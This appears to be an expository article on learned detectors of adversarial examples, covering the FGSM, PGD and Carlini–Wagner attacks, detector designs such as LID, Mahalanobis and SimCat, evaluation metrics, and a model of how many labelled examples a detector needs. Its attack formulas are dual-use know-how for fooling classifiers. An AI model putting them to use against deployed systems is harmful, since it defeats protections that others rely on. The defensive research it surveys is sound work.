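# Learned detectors of adversarial examples: training data, features and evaluation

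## What is a learned detector of adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A learned detector is a second model that receives the same inputs as the model under attack, called the protected classifier, and labels each one benign or adversarial. Designers train the detector like any two-class classifier, on labelled examples of both kinds. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixels and output a class such as "truck" or "airplane", but spam filters and programs that sort particle-physics events are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

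### The formal definition

Let f be the protected classifier and x an image whose correct class is y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The unaltered x is the source image, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of δ as a single number, so the meaning of a budget depends on the norm used. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three widely used norms: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted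 if any wrong class will do.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes a human annotator in its definition of an adversarial example, which must change the classifier's answer but not the human's. Nobody can compute distances as a human sees them, so experimenters use the norm of the pixel differences as a stand-in.

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the photograph correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same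 to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the change in the output grows with n, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. They argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

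### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, changes the image in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss L (the error score that training reduces) with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

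Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after any step that takes the image outside the budget, moves it back inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses for each image were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

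The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change δ that fools the classifier, whereas FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises the size of δ plus a constant c times a penalty, which stays positive until the classifier's score for the target class is higher than its score for every other class. The attacker looks for the smallest c that works, and can also require the target class's score to exceed the others by a set margin, which makes the classifier more confident in its mistake.

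### Why detect, when one could classify correctly?

It would be better for the classifier to label the altered panda "panda", but that has proved very hard. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later attacked it and succeeded every time. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, does help. But the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, got only 46% of images right under their strongest attack, at a time when networks could get 95% right on unaltered images. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, so researchers had turned to detecting and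 rejecting them.

A detector only has to flag an adversarial input, not recover its correct class, but the system around it then needs a safe way to handle flagged inputs. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, suggest that a face-recognition system could ask a person to check the identity, and that a semi-autonomous system could switch off its autonomy and call for a human. In other settings, the operator discards the input. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector that filters simulated particle-physics events in this way. After it removed flagged events, only about 5 to 8% of the attacks still fooled the classifier, a better result than adversarial training gave on the same data. The filter required an extra model run for every event, and a detector that was poor at recognising clean events would have discarded good data.

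Whether detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly depends on the attacker. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and detector as one system that outputs either a class or a rejection. The system is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x. Tramèr proves that one can turn such a system into an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that is robust at distance ε/2.

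The construction takes an altered image at most ε/2 away from its source. If the system accepts the image, the construction outputs the system's label. If the system rejects it, the construction searches the region within ε/2 of the altered image for any image that the system accepts, and outputs that image's label. The search always finds one, because the source image lies in that region and the system accepts it. The label is correct because everything in the region lies within ε of the source, where the system correctly labels every image it accepts.

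For a neural network, the search is far too slow to produce a usable classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites growing evidence that data limits robustness more than computing power does. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with a reject option at ε = 8/255 therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim of 90% without one at ε = 4/255, where the best CIFAR-10 classifier at the time managed about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 had claimed results that implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. The theorem concerns the worst perturbation within the budget, including those that exploit the detector's mistakes. It does not rule out detectors that catch attacks made without regard to the detector, and most training and testing uses such attacks.

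### How to make one

Metzen and colleagues give an early example. The classifier they wanted to protect was a network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, which labelled 91.3% of the test images correctly. They ran an attack against it on every training image, which produced 45,000 altered images, and labelled the benign originals 0 and the altered images 1. Then they kept the classifier fixed and trained the detector to tell the two groups apart.

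Attacks sometimes fail, and an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly is not an adversarial example under the definition above. A designer who wants accurate labels for the detector's training data runs each altered image through the classifier and keeps only those it gets wrong. Metzen and colleagues skipped this check when they built their main training set. They applied it when they tested an attacker who also tried to fool the detector, since such an attacker can always get past a detector by leaving the image unchanged.

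The detector works from d features, which are numbers computed from each input. They may be the raw pixels, the activations inside the protected classifier (which Metzen and colleagues use), or an embedding, the vector of numbers that a separate pre-trained network outputs for the image. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that a detector that reads a classifier's internal activations is tied to that classifier, because replacing the classifier may change both the number of features and their typical values.

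Training the detector is then ordinary supervised learning. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the designer can read as the probability that the input is adversarial. Finally, the designer chooses a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign images. This tradeoff can be poor. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset the detectors' designers had made no claims about, catching 70% of the adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of the benign ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector did better. On a test set that was half benign and half adversarial, where guessing would score 50%, it was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

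### Where the labels come from

The attack program labels a detector's training data automatically, since whoever runs the program knows which images it altered. In most of machine learning, people have to label the data by hand. For a published attack, only computing time limits the supply of labelled examples. FGSM needs a single backward pass through the network per image, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this suits it to tasks that require many adversarial examples. Stronger attacks need more computation, though a defender can plan for it. In one set of experiments, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per image. Metzen and colleagues used only ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, partly to limit the computation needed to generate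 the attacks.

When an unpublished attack turns up in use, the defender has no program for generating examples and must rely on those that somebody has caught. Catching one means noticing that the classifier was wrong and then working out that the image had been tampered with, which is difficult because classifiers also make many mistakes on unaltered images. After a week, the defender might have five confirmed examples, or one. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *MetaAdvDet* that training a detector takes tens of thousands of samples, and that new attacks appear much faster than anyone can collect that many.

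Small labelled sets matter because a defender facing a new attack has many benign images and many examples of old attacks, but only a few shots of the new one. A shot is one labelled example per class. How well a detector performs with so few examples depends on its features and on how closely the new attack resembles those in its training set.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a tester gives a detector 100 adversarial and 100 benign images, with these results (the figures are invented):

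| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, here 90/100 or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign images that it flags, here 5/100 or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flags that are correct (90/95, about 95%). In counts, F1 is (2 × correct flags) / (2 × correct flags + all errors), or 180/(180 + 5 + 10) ≈ 0.92. Unlike the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, precision and F1 depend on the proportion of adversarial images in the test.

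All of the figures in the table depend on the chosen threshold. The AUC (area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. If two adversarial images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two benign images score 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold an operator would set.

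### From 2017 to 2026

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning; Wiyatno and colleagues mention an early case study on an email spam filter. Many detectors for neural networks appeared around 2017. In May of that year, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten of them, from seven papers, with attacks tailored to each one. Tramèr notes that many later detectors were also defeated. *Learning to Verify* (2026) traces the development of detectors from small networks that read a classifier's intermediate features to methods that compare behaviour across layers, most of which still rely on a score derived from the classifier's internal response. Two other 2026 papers are *GraphRectify*, which moves a detector from one classifier to another, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, which takes its features from models that relate pictures to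 text. Both include attacks tailored to the detector.

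## What kinds of detector have been built?

A designer can train a neural network on images labelled benign or adversarial and let it learn what separates the two. Alternatively, the designer can choose a few features in advance, based on some idea of what happens to an attacked image inside the classifier, and use the labels only to weight those features. The best-known designs date from 2016 to 2021 and range from one approach to the other. They also differ in how much access they need to the protected classifier.

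### Networks trained on labels

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a binary classifier to tell clean images from adversarial ones, and reported that it was right more than 99% of the time. Their detector takes the image's pixels as input (784 for an MNIST digit) and learns which patterns matter entirely from labelled examples. Running such a detector requires only the image, though the designer uses the protected classifier beforehand to generate attacks for training.

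Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to a hidden layer of the protected classifier so that it could use features the classifier had already learned to extract. On CIFAR-10, the best of the layers they tried depended on the attack. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM in several small steps, the detector did best at a middle layer, where the features are fairly abstract but the classifier has not yet reduced the image's resolution. A later layer was better for DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest boundary between classes.

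Metzen and colleagues took their results as evidence that the attacks they tested produce fairly regular perturbations. Many different perturbations may fool the classifier on a given image, and if attacks produced them haphazardly, a small detector network would have nothing general to learn.

In their ImageNet experiment, Metzen and colleagues protected VGG16, a standard 16-layer classifier, with a detector that read its activations after the fourth pooling layer. At that depth, VGG16 represents a photograph as 512 grids of 14 by 14 numbers, so the detector had 100,352 inputs. It passed them through five convolutional layers with 196 filters each. Although they called the detector small, it had about 2.3 million weights, which they fitted to 10,000 photographs and their altered versions, each labelled as original or altered.

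This worked for most of the attacks they tried, with accuracies of 85% or more, but the detector did no better than chance against one iterative attack with a small L2 budget. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised the small-budget version with 78% accuracy, so the attack was detectable. Metzen and colleagues suggested that the first detector's training had got stuck in a poor solution, which is a risk when a network has to find its own features from faint signals.

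Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added an output class for adversarial inputs to the classifier instead of building a separate detector. They first attacked an ordinary classifier on its own training images. They then trained a new classifier on batches made up of two thirds benign images, with their usual labels, and one third adversarial images, with the new label.

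Before adding the extra class, the researchers tried a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with the training data. On MNIST, the test reliably detected a batch of 50 FGSM images, but it never reliably detected an attack on decision trees that changed only about one pixel per image. It also could not identify which inputs in a mixed batch were adversarial, whereas the extra class gives an answer for each input.

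Grosse and colleagues tested the new classifier on adversarial examples made to attack it, rather than reusing the old ones. On MNIST, the classifier put 99.9% of FGSM images in the extra class, along with 84% of those from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few carefully chosen pixels. Its accuracy on benign digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On Android apps, where the task was to recognise malware, the classifier put none of the new JSMA examples in the extra class. The attacker had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3, but the attack still worked almost every time.

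The extra class also makes detection hard to add to a system already in use, because the operator has to replace the classifier. A detector like the one Metzen and colleagues built leaves the classifier's weights and answers unchanged.

### Statistics of filter outputs

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for differences between normal and adversarial images before they designed a detector. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much a set of points varies along them, to the activations of VGG-16. Adversarial images varied less than normal ones along the first 500 to 700 directions, but more along at least the last 1,000, where normal images hardly vary. Along those last directions, some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average.

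A classifier that used the last directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because those directions have almost no influence on the class the network chooses, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces without undoing the attack.

Li and Li's final detector uses the convolutional layers. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each location in the image, and Li and Li treated this grid as a sample from a distribution. They recorded its minimum, maximum and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They took a sixth set of statistics from PCA, computing the directions and the normal spread along them from normal images alone. A layer with K filters therefore gives 6K features, or 384 for the first layer of VGG-16.

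The classifiers that use these features form a cascade, with one support vector machine (SVM) per layer. A linear SVM gives each feature a weight and separates two classes with a flat boundary, leaving as wide a gap as possible. The first SVM uses statistics from the first layer, passes the images that look clearly normal, and sends the rest to the second SVM, which also uses the second layer's statistics. In early trials on VGG-16, the first SVM alone passed more than 80% of normal images without passing any adversarial ones.

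An adversarial image is detected only if every stage flags it, so small losses add up. Li and Li set each stage for VGG-16 to flag 98% of the adversarial images that reached it. Nine such stages would together flag 0.98⁹, or about 83%.

They trained the cascade on 2,000 adversarial and 45,000 normal images, and tested it on another 2,000 adversarial and 5,000 normal ones. A detector that called every test image normal would be right 71% of the time. The cascade was right 90.7% of the time on VGG-16 and 83.4% on AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers.

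### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reduced each layer to a single number. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows as one looks further out. If the data lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points. If they fill a solid, it takes in eight times as many. In general, if a radius r₁ encloses a volume V₁ and a radius r₂ encloses V₂, the dimension is

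m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

To apply this at a single point x, let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn example lies within distance r of x. Then

LID(x) = lim(r→0) r · F′(r) / F(r)

If F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ, the formula gives m, as it should.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack that can change every pixel is likely to push the image slightly off that region into the surrounding space, which has many more dimensions.

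Nobody knows F exactly, so the detector estimates LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) ]⁻¹

Suppose k is 4. If the neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is about 1.7. If they lie at 2.8, 3.3, 3.7 and 4, it is about 6.4. The furthest neighbour is equally far away in both cases, but in the second the other neighbours are almost as far away, as is typical in a space with many dimensions. Simpler measures, such as the number of neighbours within a fixed distance or the average distance to them, can miss this difference. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, both of these measures are the same for a normal and an adversarial point, but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

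To build the detector, Ma and colleagues took benign images in batches of 100 and made two altered copies of each, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. They ran all three versions through the protected classifier. At every layer, they measured the distances between each version's activations and those of the benign images in the batch, and computed LID from the 20 smallest distances (30 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers). They labelled the noisy images non-adversarial, like the untouched ones, so that the detector would not learn to flag ordinary noise.

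Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had 26 layers, counting steps such as pooling, so each image became 26 numbers. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and converts the total into a probability that the image is adversarial. Training the detector on adversarial labels therefore means fitting 27 numbers. They also used the labels to choose the value of k that gave the best detection.

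The detector had an AUC of 0.989 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.914 for a detector based on how densely benign examples surround the image. The first detector's AUC was lower against the single-step FGSM attack, at 0.824.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features lie from those of the benign images in the nearest class. Let f(x) be the features of image x at some layer, and μ_c the average of those features over the benign training images in class c. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies around its class average and which features vary together. All classes share the same Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance from x to class c is

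D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the layer's score is M(x) = −min_c D_c(x). A benign image should be close to some class and have a score near zero. Dividing by the covariance means that a given shift counts for more if it is in a direction along which benign images seldom vary.

The formula suits features that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution within each class. Lee and colleagues had an indirect reason to expect such features. If the features follow Gaussians with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take the same mathematical form as a neural network's usual output. A network with that output need not have Gaussian features, so they also checked by experiment. Assigning each image to the class with the smallest D_c matched the accuracy of the network's own output.

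Here is an example with invented numbers. The protected classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, and the detector reads two of its layers. At the later layer there are only two features:

- The benign cats average (2, 2) and the benign dogs (6, 2).
- The first feature has a variance of 4, the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

An image has features (2, 4). Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16 from the cats and 4²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 20 from the dogs. The cats are nearer, so the distance for this layer is 16. A second image, with features (0, 2), is the same straight-line distance from the cat average, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 2²/4 = 1 because cats often differ by that much in the first feature.

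The earlier layer, by the same calculation, gives distances of 6 for the first image and 2 for the second. Suppose that logistic regression, fitted to labelled examples, has settled on weights of 0.4 for the later layer and 0.2 for the earlier one, with an offset of −5. The totals are then:

- first image: 0.4 × 16 + 0.2 × 6 − 5 = 2.6, a probability of 0.93;
- second image: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 5 = −4.2, a probability of 0.01.

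With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the first image and passes the second.

Before scoring each image, Lee and colleagues changed it very slightly in the direction that raises its score, using the same kind of gradient calculation as FGSM, because this tends to move benign and abnormal images further apart. They also averaged each filter's output over the whole image to keep the number of features manageable. They fitted the logistic regression on 10% of the test images and evaluated the detector on the rest.

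On a 34-layer ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, and LID had an AUC of 0.822. Ma and colleagues had reported 0.989 for LID on the same attack and dataset, using a smaller and less accurate classifier. Neither paper explains the gap between the two LID results, but it is larger than most of the differences between competing detectors, so an AUC from one paper is a poor guide to how a method will rank in another.

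### Combining the scores

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) found that different detectors catch different adversarial images, and combined three of them in a system called ENAD. At each of four layers, ENAD computes LID, the Mahalanobis score and a score from a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around benign examples and measures where a new input lies relative to it. A single logistic regression combines the resulting 12 numbers for each image.

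Craighero and colleagues tested every combination of two classifiers, three datasets and four attacks. ENAD had the best AUC, or tied for it, in 22 of the 24 settings. The gain was largest where single detectors performed poorly. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet classifier, ENAD scored 0.894 and the best single detector 0.852. Against Carlini–Wagner on ResNet, ENAD scored 0.965, only slightly above the Mahalanobis detector's 0.959. Computing all three scores takes about as long as running the three detectors separately.

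### How much depends on adversarial labels

The table compares the designs. The counts of features and weights are for one experiment each and follow from the sizes of the networks.

| Design | What the detector takes in | Features | Numbers fitted to adversarial labels | Access to the protected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on pixels (Gong and colleagues) | The image | 784 for an MNIST digit | Every weight in the network | None once trained |
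| Network on a hidden layer (Metzen and colleagues) | Activations at one layer | 100,352 on VGG16 | About 2.3 million | Reads one layer |
| Extra output class (Grosse and colleagues) | The classifier's own input | 955 for an Android app | Every weight in the classifier, about 232,000 for the app classifier | Replaces the classifier |
| Filter statistics (Li and Li) | Six statistics per filter | 384 at VGG-16's first layer | One per feature and an offset, at each stage | Reads the convolutional layers |
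| LID (Ma and colleagues) | One estimate per layer | 26 on CIFAR-10 | 27 | Reads every layer |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | One score per layer used | 4 in Craighero and colleagues' tests | 5 | Reads several layers and computes gradients |
| ENAD (Craighero and colleagues) | Three scores per layer | 12 | 13 | Reads several layers |

The Mahalanobis detector uses labels to fit only five numbers, but it estimates many more from benign images, which the defender already has from training the protected classifier. For a layer with 512 features and a classifier with ten classes, the class averages contain 5,120 numbers and the covariance matrix another 131,328. LID also needs benign images to measure distances from. A network on raw pixels has to learn from the labels both what to look for and how much of it should count as suspicious. A linear detector on a frozen embedding falls in between,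 with one weight to fit for each of perhaps hundreds of features. The number of labelled attacks that a detector needs should therefore vary a great deal between designs.

A detector with only a few learned weights can still overfit to the attacks it was trained on. Craighero and colleagues measured how well each layer's score detected attacks by itself. The middle layers worked best against FGSM on all three datasets, while the last layer worked best against the basic iterative method. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the best layer depended on the dataset. Logistic regression trained on one attack will therefore give the most weight to the layers that best detect that attack.

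Choosing the features in advance also has a drawback. If an attack leaves LID at its usual value, a detector that uses only LID will miss the attack however many labelled examples it gets. For example, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, LID was ineffective at characterising adversarial examples made on a different network and then used against the protected one. A network trained on pixels or activations could in principle learn some other sign of the attack, given enough examples.

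### A recent example

Designers still train detector networks directly on labelled examples. *Shapes are not enough* does this for particle physics, using clean and adversarial events that all came from simulations.

The benign label in that detector's training data is also open to question, because the detector has to work on events from a real experiment. The physicists ran it on real events, which they treated as clean, and compared the results with those for clean simulated events. Even at strict thresholds (above 0.8), the detector accepted about 80% of clean events. But it flagged some of the real ones, and the physicists concluded that real clean events may not all behave like their simulated counterparts.

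## How many labelled adversarial examples does a detector need?

Published detectors have been trained on anywhere from two attacked images to tens of thousands. Much of the difference comes from how many features the detector uses and how far the attack moves them. A simple model shows how these two factors combine.

### A model of learning from few examples

As a simplified example, suppose that each input gives d features. Across benign inputs, the features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀ and identity covariance, so every feature has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Across adversarial inputs, they follow the same distribution, except that the mean is μ₁, a distance Δ from μ₀.

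The designer has n labelled examples of each class. The detector averages the benign examples to get m₀ and the adversarial ones to get m₁, and uses the difference w = m₁ − m₀ to estimate the direction in which the attack moves the features. The score of a new input x is w·x, its projection on that direction, and a high score means "adversarial". We assume the designer knows the best threshold, which is halfway between the true average scores of the two classes.

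In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) detect adversarial images with a single direction extracted from the hidden states of a model that handles both pictures and text.

The accuracy follows in three steps:

1. Write δ for the true shift, μ₁ − μ₀. Within each class, the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w‖, and the two class averages are w·δ apart. Each average therefore lies w·δ/2 from the threshold, and the detector is right with probability Φ(w·δ / 2‖w‖), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.
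2. The estimate w equals δ plus an error. The errors average out to zero, so w·δ is typically about δ·δ, or Δ².
3. An average of n examples has a variance of 1/n in each feature, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 2/n. Over d features these errors add 2d/n to the squared length of w, which is therefore about Δ² + 2d/n.

Putting the pieces together gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2d/n)) )

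With unlimited examples the noise term 2d/n vanishes and the accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), which is 84% for Δ = 2. No amount of training data raises it further, because the two classes overlap. With fewer examples, the same shift gives these accuracies:

| Features | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| 2,048 | 53% | 59% | 72% | 84% |

A detector with 2,048 features and five examples of each class hardly beats a coin toss. Each feature contributes only a small error to w, but together the errors swamp the true shift. Since d and n enter the formula only as d/n, a detector with forty times as many features needs forty times as many examples to reach the same accuracy, provided Δ stays the same. (Dropping features can also reduce Δ.)

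The size of the shift matters even more. When examples are scarce, the number inside Φ is roughly Δ²√n / √(8d), so an attack that moves the features half as far takes about sixteen times as many examples to learn. A count of examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget.

### Pairing attacked images with their sources

The calculation above treats the benign and adversarial examples as unrelated. But a designer who runs the attack has the source image of every adversarial example and can use it as the benign example. An adversarial image of a truck has much in common with the original image, and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share.

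Let ρ be the correlation between a feature's value in the source image and its value in the attacked copy. The difference between the two values has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ), so the noise term shrinks from 2d/n to

2(1 − ρ)d/n

With ρ = 0.9, five pairs are as useful as fifty unrelated examples of each class. For 2,048 features, that raises the accuracy from 53% to 59%. With ρ = 0.99, they are as useful as 500 unrelated examples of each class, and the accuracy is 72%. The maximum accuracy stays at 84% because the detector has to classify a new input without its source.

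Instead of pairing, a defender can estimate μ₀ from the thousands of benign images usually available. That is enough to fix μ₀ almost exactly, so only the adversarial average is noisy and the noise term halves to d/n. Pairing gives less noise than this whenever ρ exceeds 0.5, but it requires the source images, and a defender who catches an unfamiliar attack in use has only the altered version.

### Where real features differ

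Real attacks do not shift every image by the same amount in the same direction. They may change the spread of the features instead of the average, as Li and Li found in VGG-16. A detector that relies on the difference between the clean and adversarial averages misses a change in spread, however many examples it is trained on.

The features of a real embedding are also correlated. If 2,048 features mostly vary together in a few dozen groups, their estimation errors do too, and the detector learns as though it had far fewer features.

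Most practical detectors use logistic regression with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the detector from relying on chance patterns in a few examples. When the penalty is very strong and the classes are equal in size, the weights point along the difference between the two class averages, as in the model. A weaker penalty lets the weights account for correlations between features, but risks fitting noise.

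### SimCat's learning curves

*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) measured the accuracy of a detector, SimCat, trained on very small datasets. SimCat applies regularised logistic regression to an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so training fits 2,049 parameters. The penalty on the squared weights had the same strength in every experiment.

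The embedding comes from SimCLR, which trains an encoder on unlabelled pictures. It makes two altered views of each picture and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of different pictures apart. Moayeri and Feizi used an encoder that others had trained on ImageNet and kept it frozen. Fitting the detector is then a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, which may have happened with Metzen and colleagues' detector.

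They chose SimCLR after looking at a study in which people saw an image beside its attacked copy for two seconds and judged whether the two were the same. Across attacks and attack strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference rose with the distance between the images' SimCLR embeddings (correlation 0.85). Distances also varied less between kinds of attack when measured in embeddings than when measured in pixels.

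For comparison, Moayeri and Feizi trained the same logistic regression on features from a supervised ImageNet network with the same architecture. The table gives the accuracy of SimCat and of the supervised features in per cent. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Attacked images per attack | SVHN, PGD with L∞ budget 8/255: SimCat | Same attack: supervised | SVHN, PGD with L2 budget 1.0: SimCat | Same attack: supervised | ImageNet, eight attacks together: SimCat | Same attacks: supervised |
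|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.3 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 54.5 | – | – |
| 5 | 82.5 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 63.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| 25 | 92.4 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 66.9 |
| 50 | 94.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| 100 | – | – | – | – | 79.2 | 74.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the detector achieves over 85% accuracy with five SVHN pairs under the L∞ attack, but the paper's table lists 82.5%. Accuracy exceeds 85% with ten pairs.

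On ImageNet, the counts are per attack. With eight attacks and one clean image for every attacked one, five examples per attack make 80 training images, and 100 make 1,600. The curve is lower and flatter, possibly because one detector has to catch all eight attacks, including some that recolour the image or bend it slightly. Identifying which attack was used takes even more data. A version of SimCat that does this was right 27.1% of the time with five examples per attack and 58.1% with 100, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

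Each figure averages ten trials with different random training images, and each source image and its attacked copy were either both in the training set or both in the test set. Moayeri and Feizi had only about 200 attacked images per attack for training and testing combined, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also used strong versions of the ImageNet attacks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, they fixed the constant c at 0.25 instead of searching for the smallest value that worked, which gives a larger perturbation. According to the formula, detecting subtler attacks would take many more examples.

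The detector trained on two SVHN pairs is 77% accurate, which is too low for a usable filter. If its mistakes were evenly divided between benign and adversarial images, it would flag 23% of benign images.

### How the formula compares with the curves

For 2,048 uncorrelated features and Δ = 2, the formula predicts about 52% accuracy from two examples of each class. SimCat reached 77.3%. The formula still fits the general shape of SimCat's curves well if both Δ and the noise term are free parameters. Matching the two ends of the L∞ curve gives Δ ≈ 3.4 and a noise term of about 95/n. The formula then predicts 85%, 90% and 93% at 5, 10 and 25 pairs, and the measured values are 82.5%, 88.5% and 92.4%. The L2 curve gives Δ ≈ 2.7 and a noise term of about 211/n, with predictions within about 2.5 percentage points of the measurements at the same three points.

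With 2,048 uncorrelated features and no pairing, the noise term would be 4,096/n, which is 19 to 43 times as large. Pairing alone would explain the reduction if ρ were about 0.95 to 0.98, and redundancy alone would explain it if the embedding behaved like one with 50 to 100 uncorrelated features. Moayeri and Feizi say that arbitrary clean images worked well enough in place of the sources, which suggests that redundancy accounts for much of the reduction, but they give no separate curve for unpaired data. The fit is only suggestive, since it uses two adjustable parameters to describe five points.

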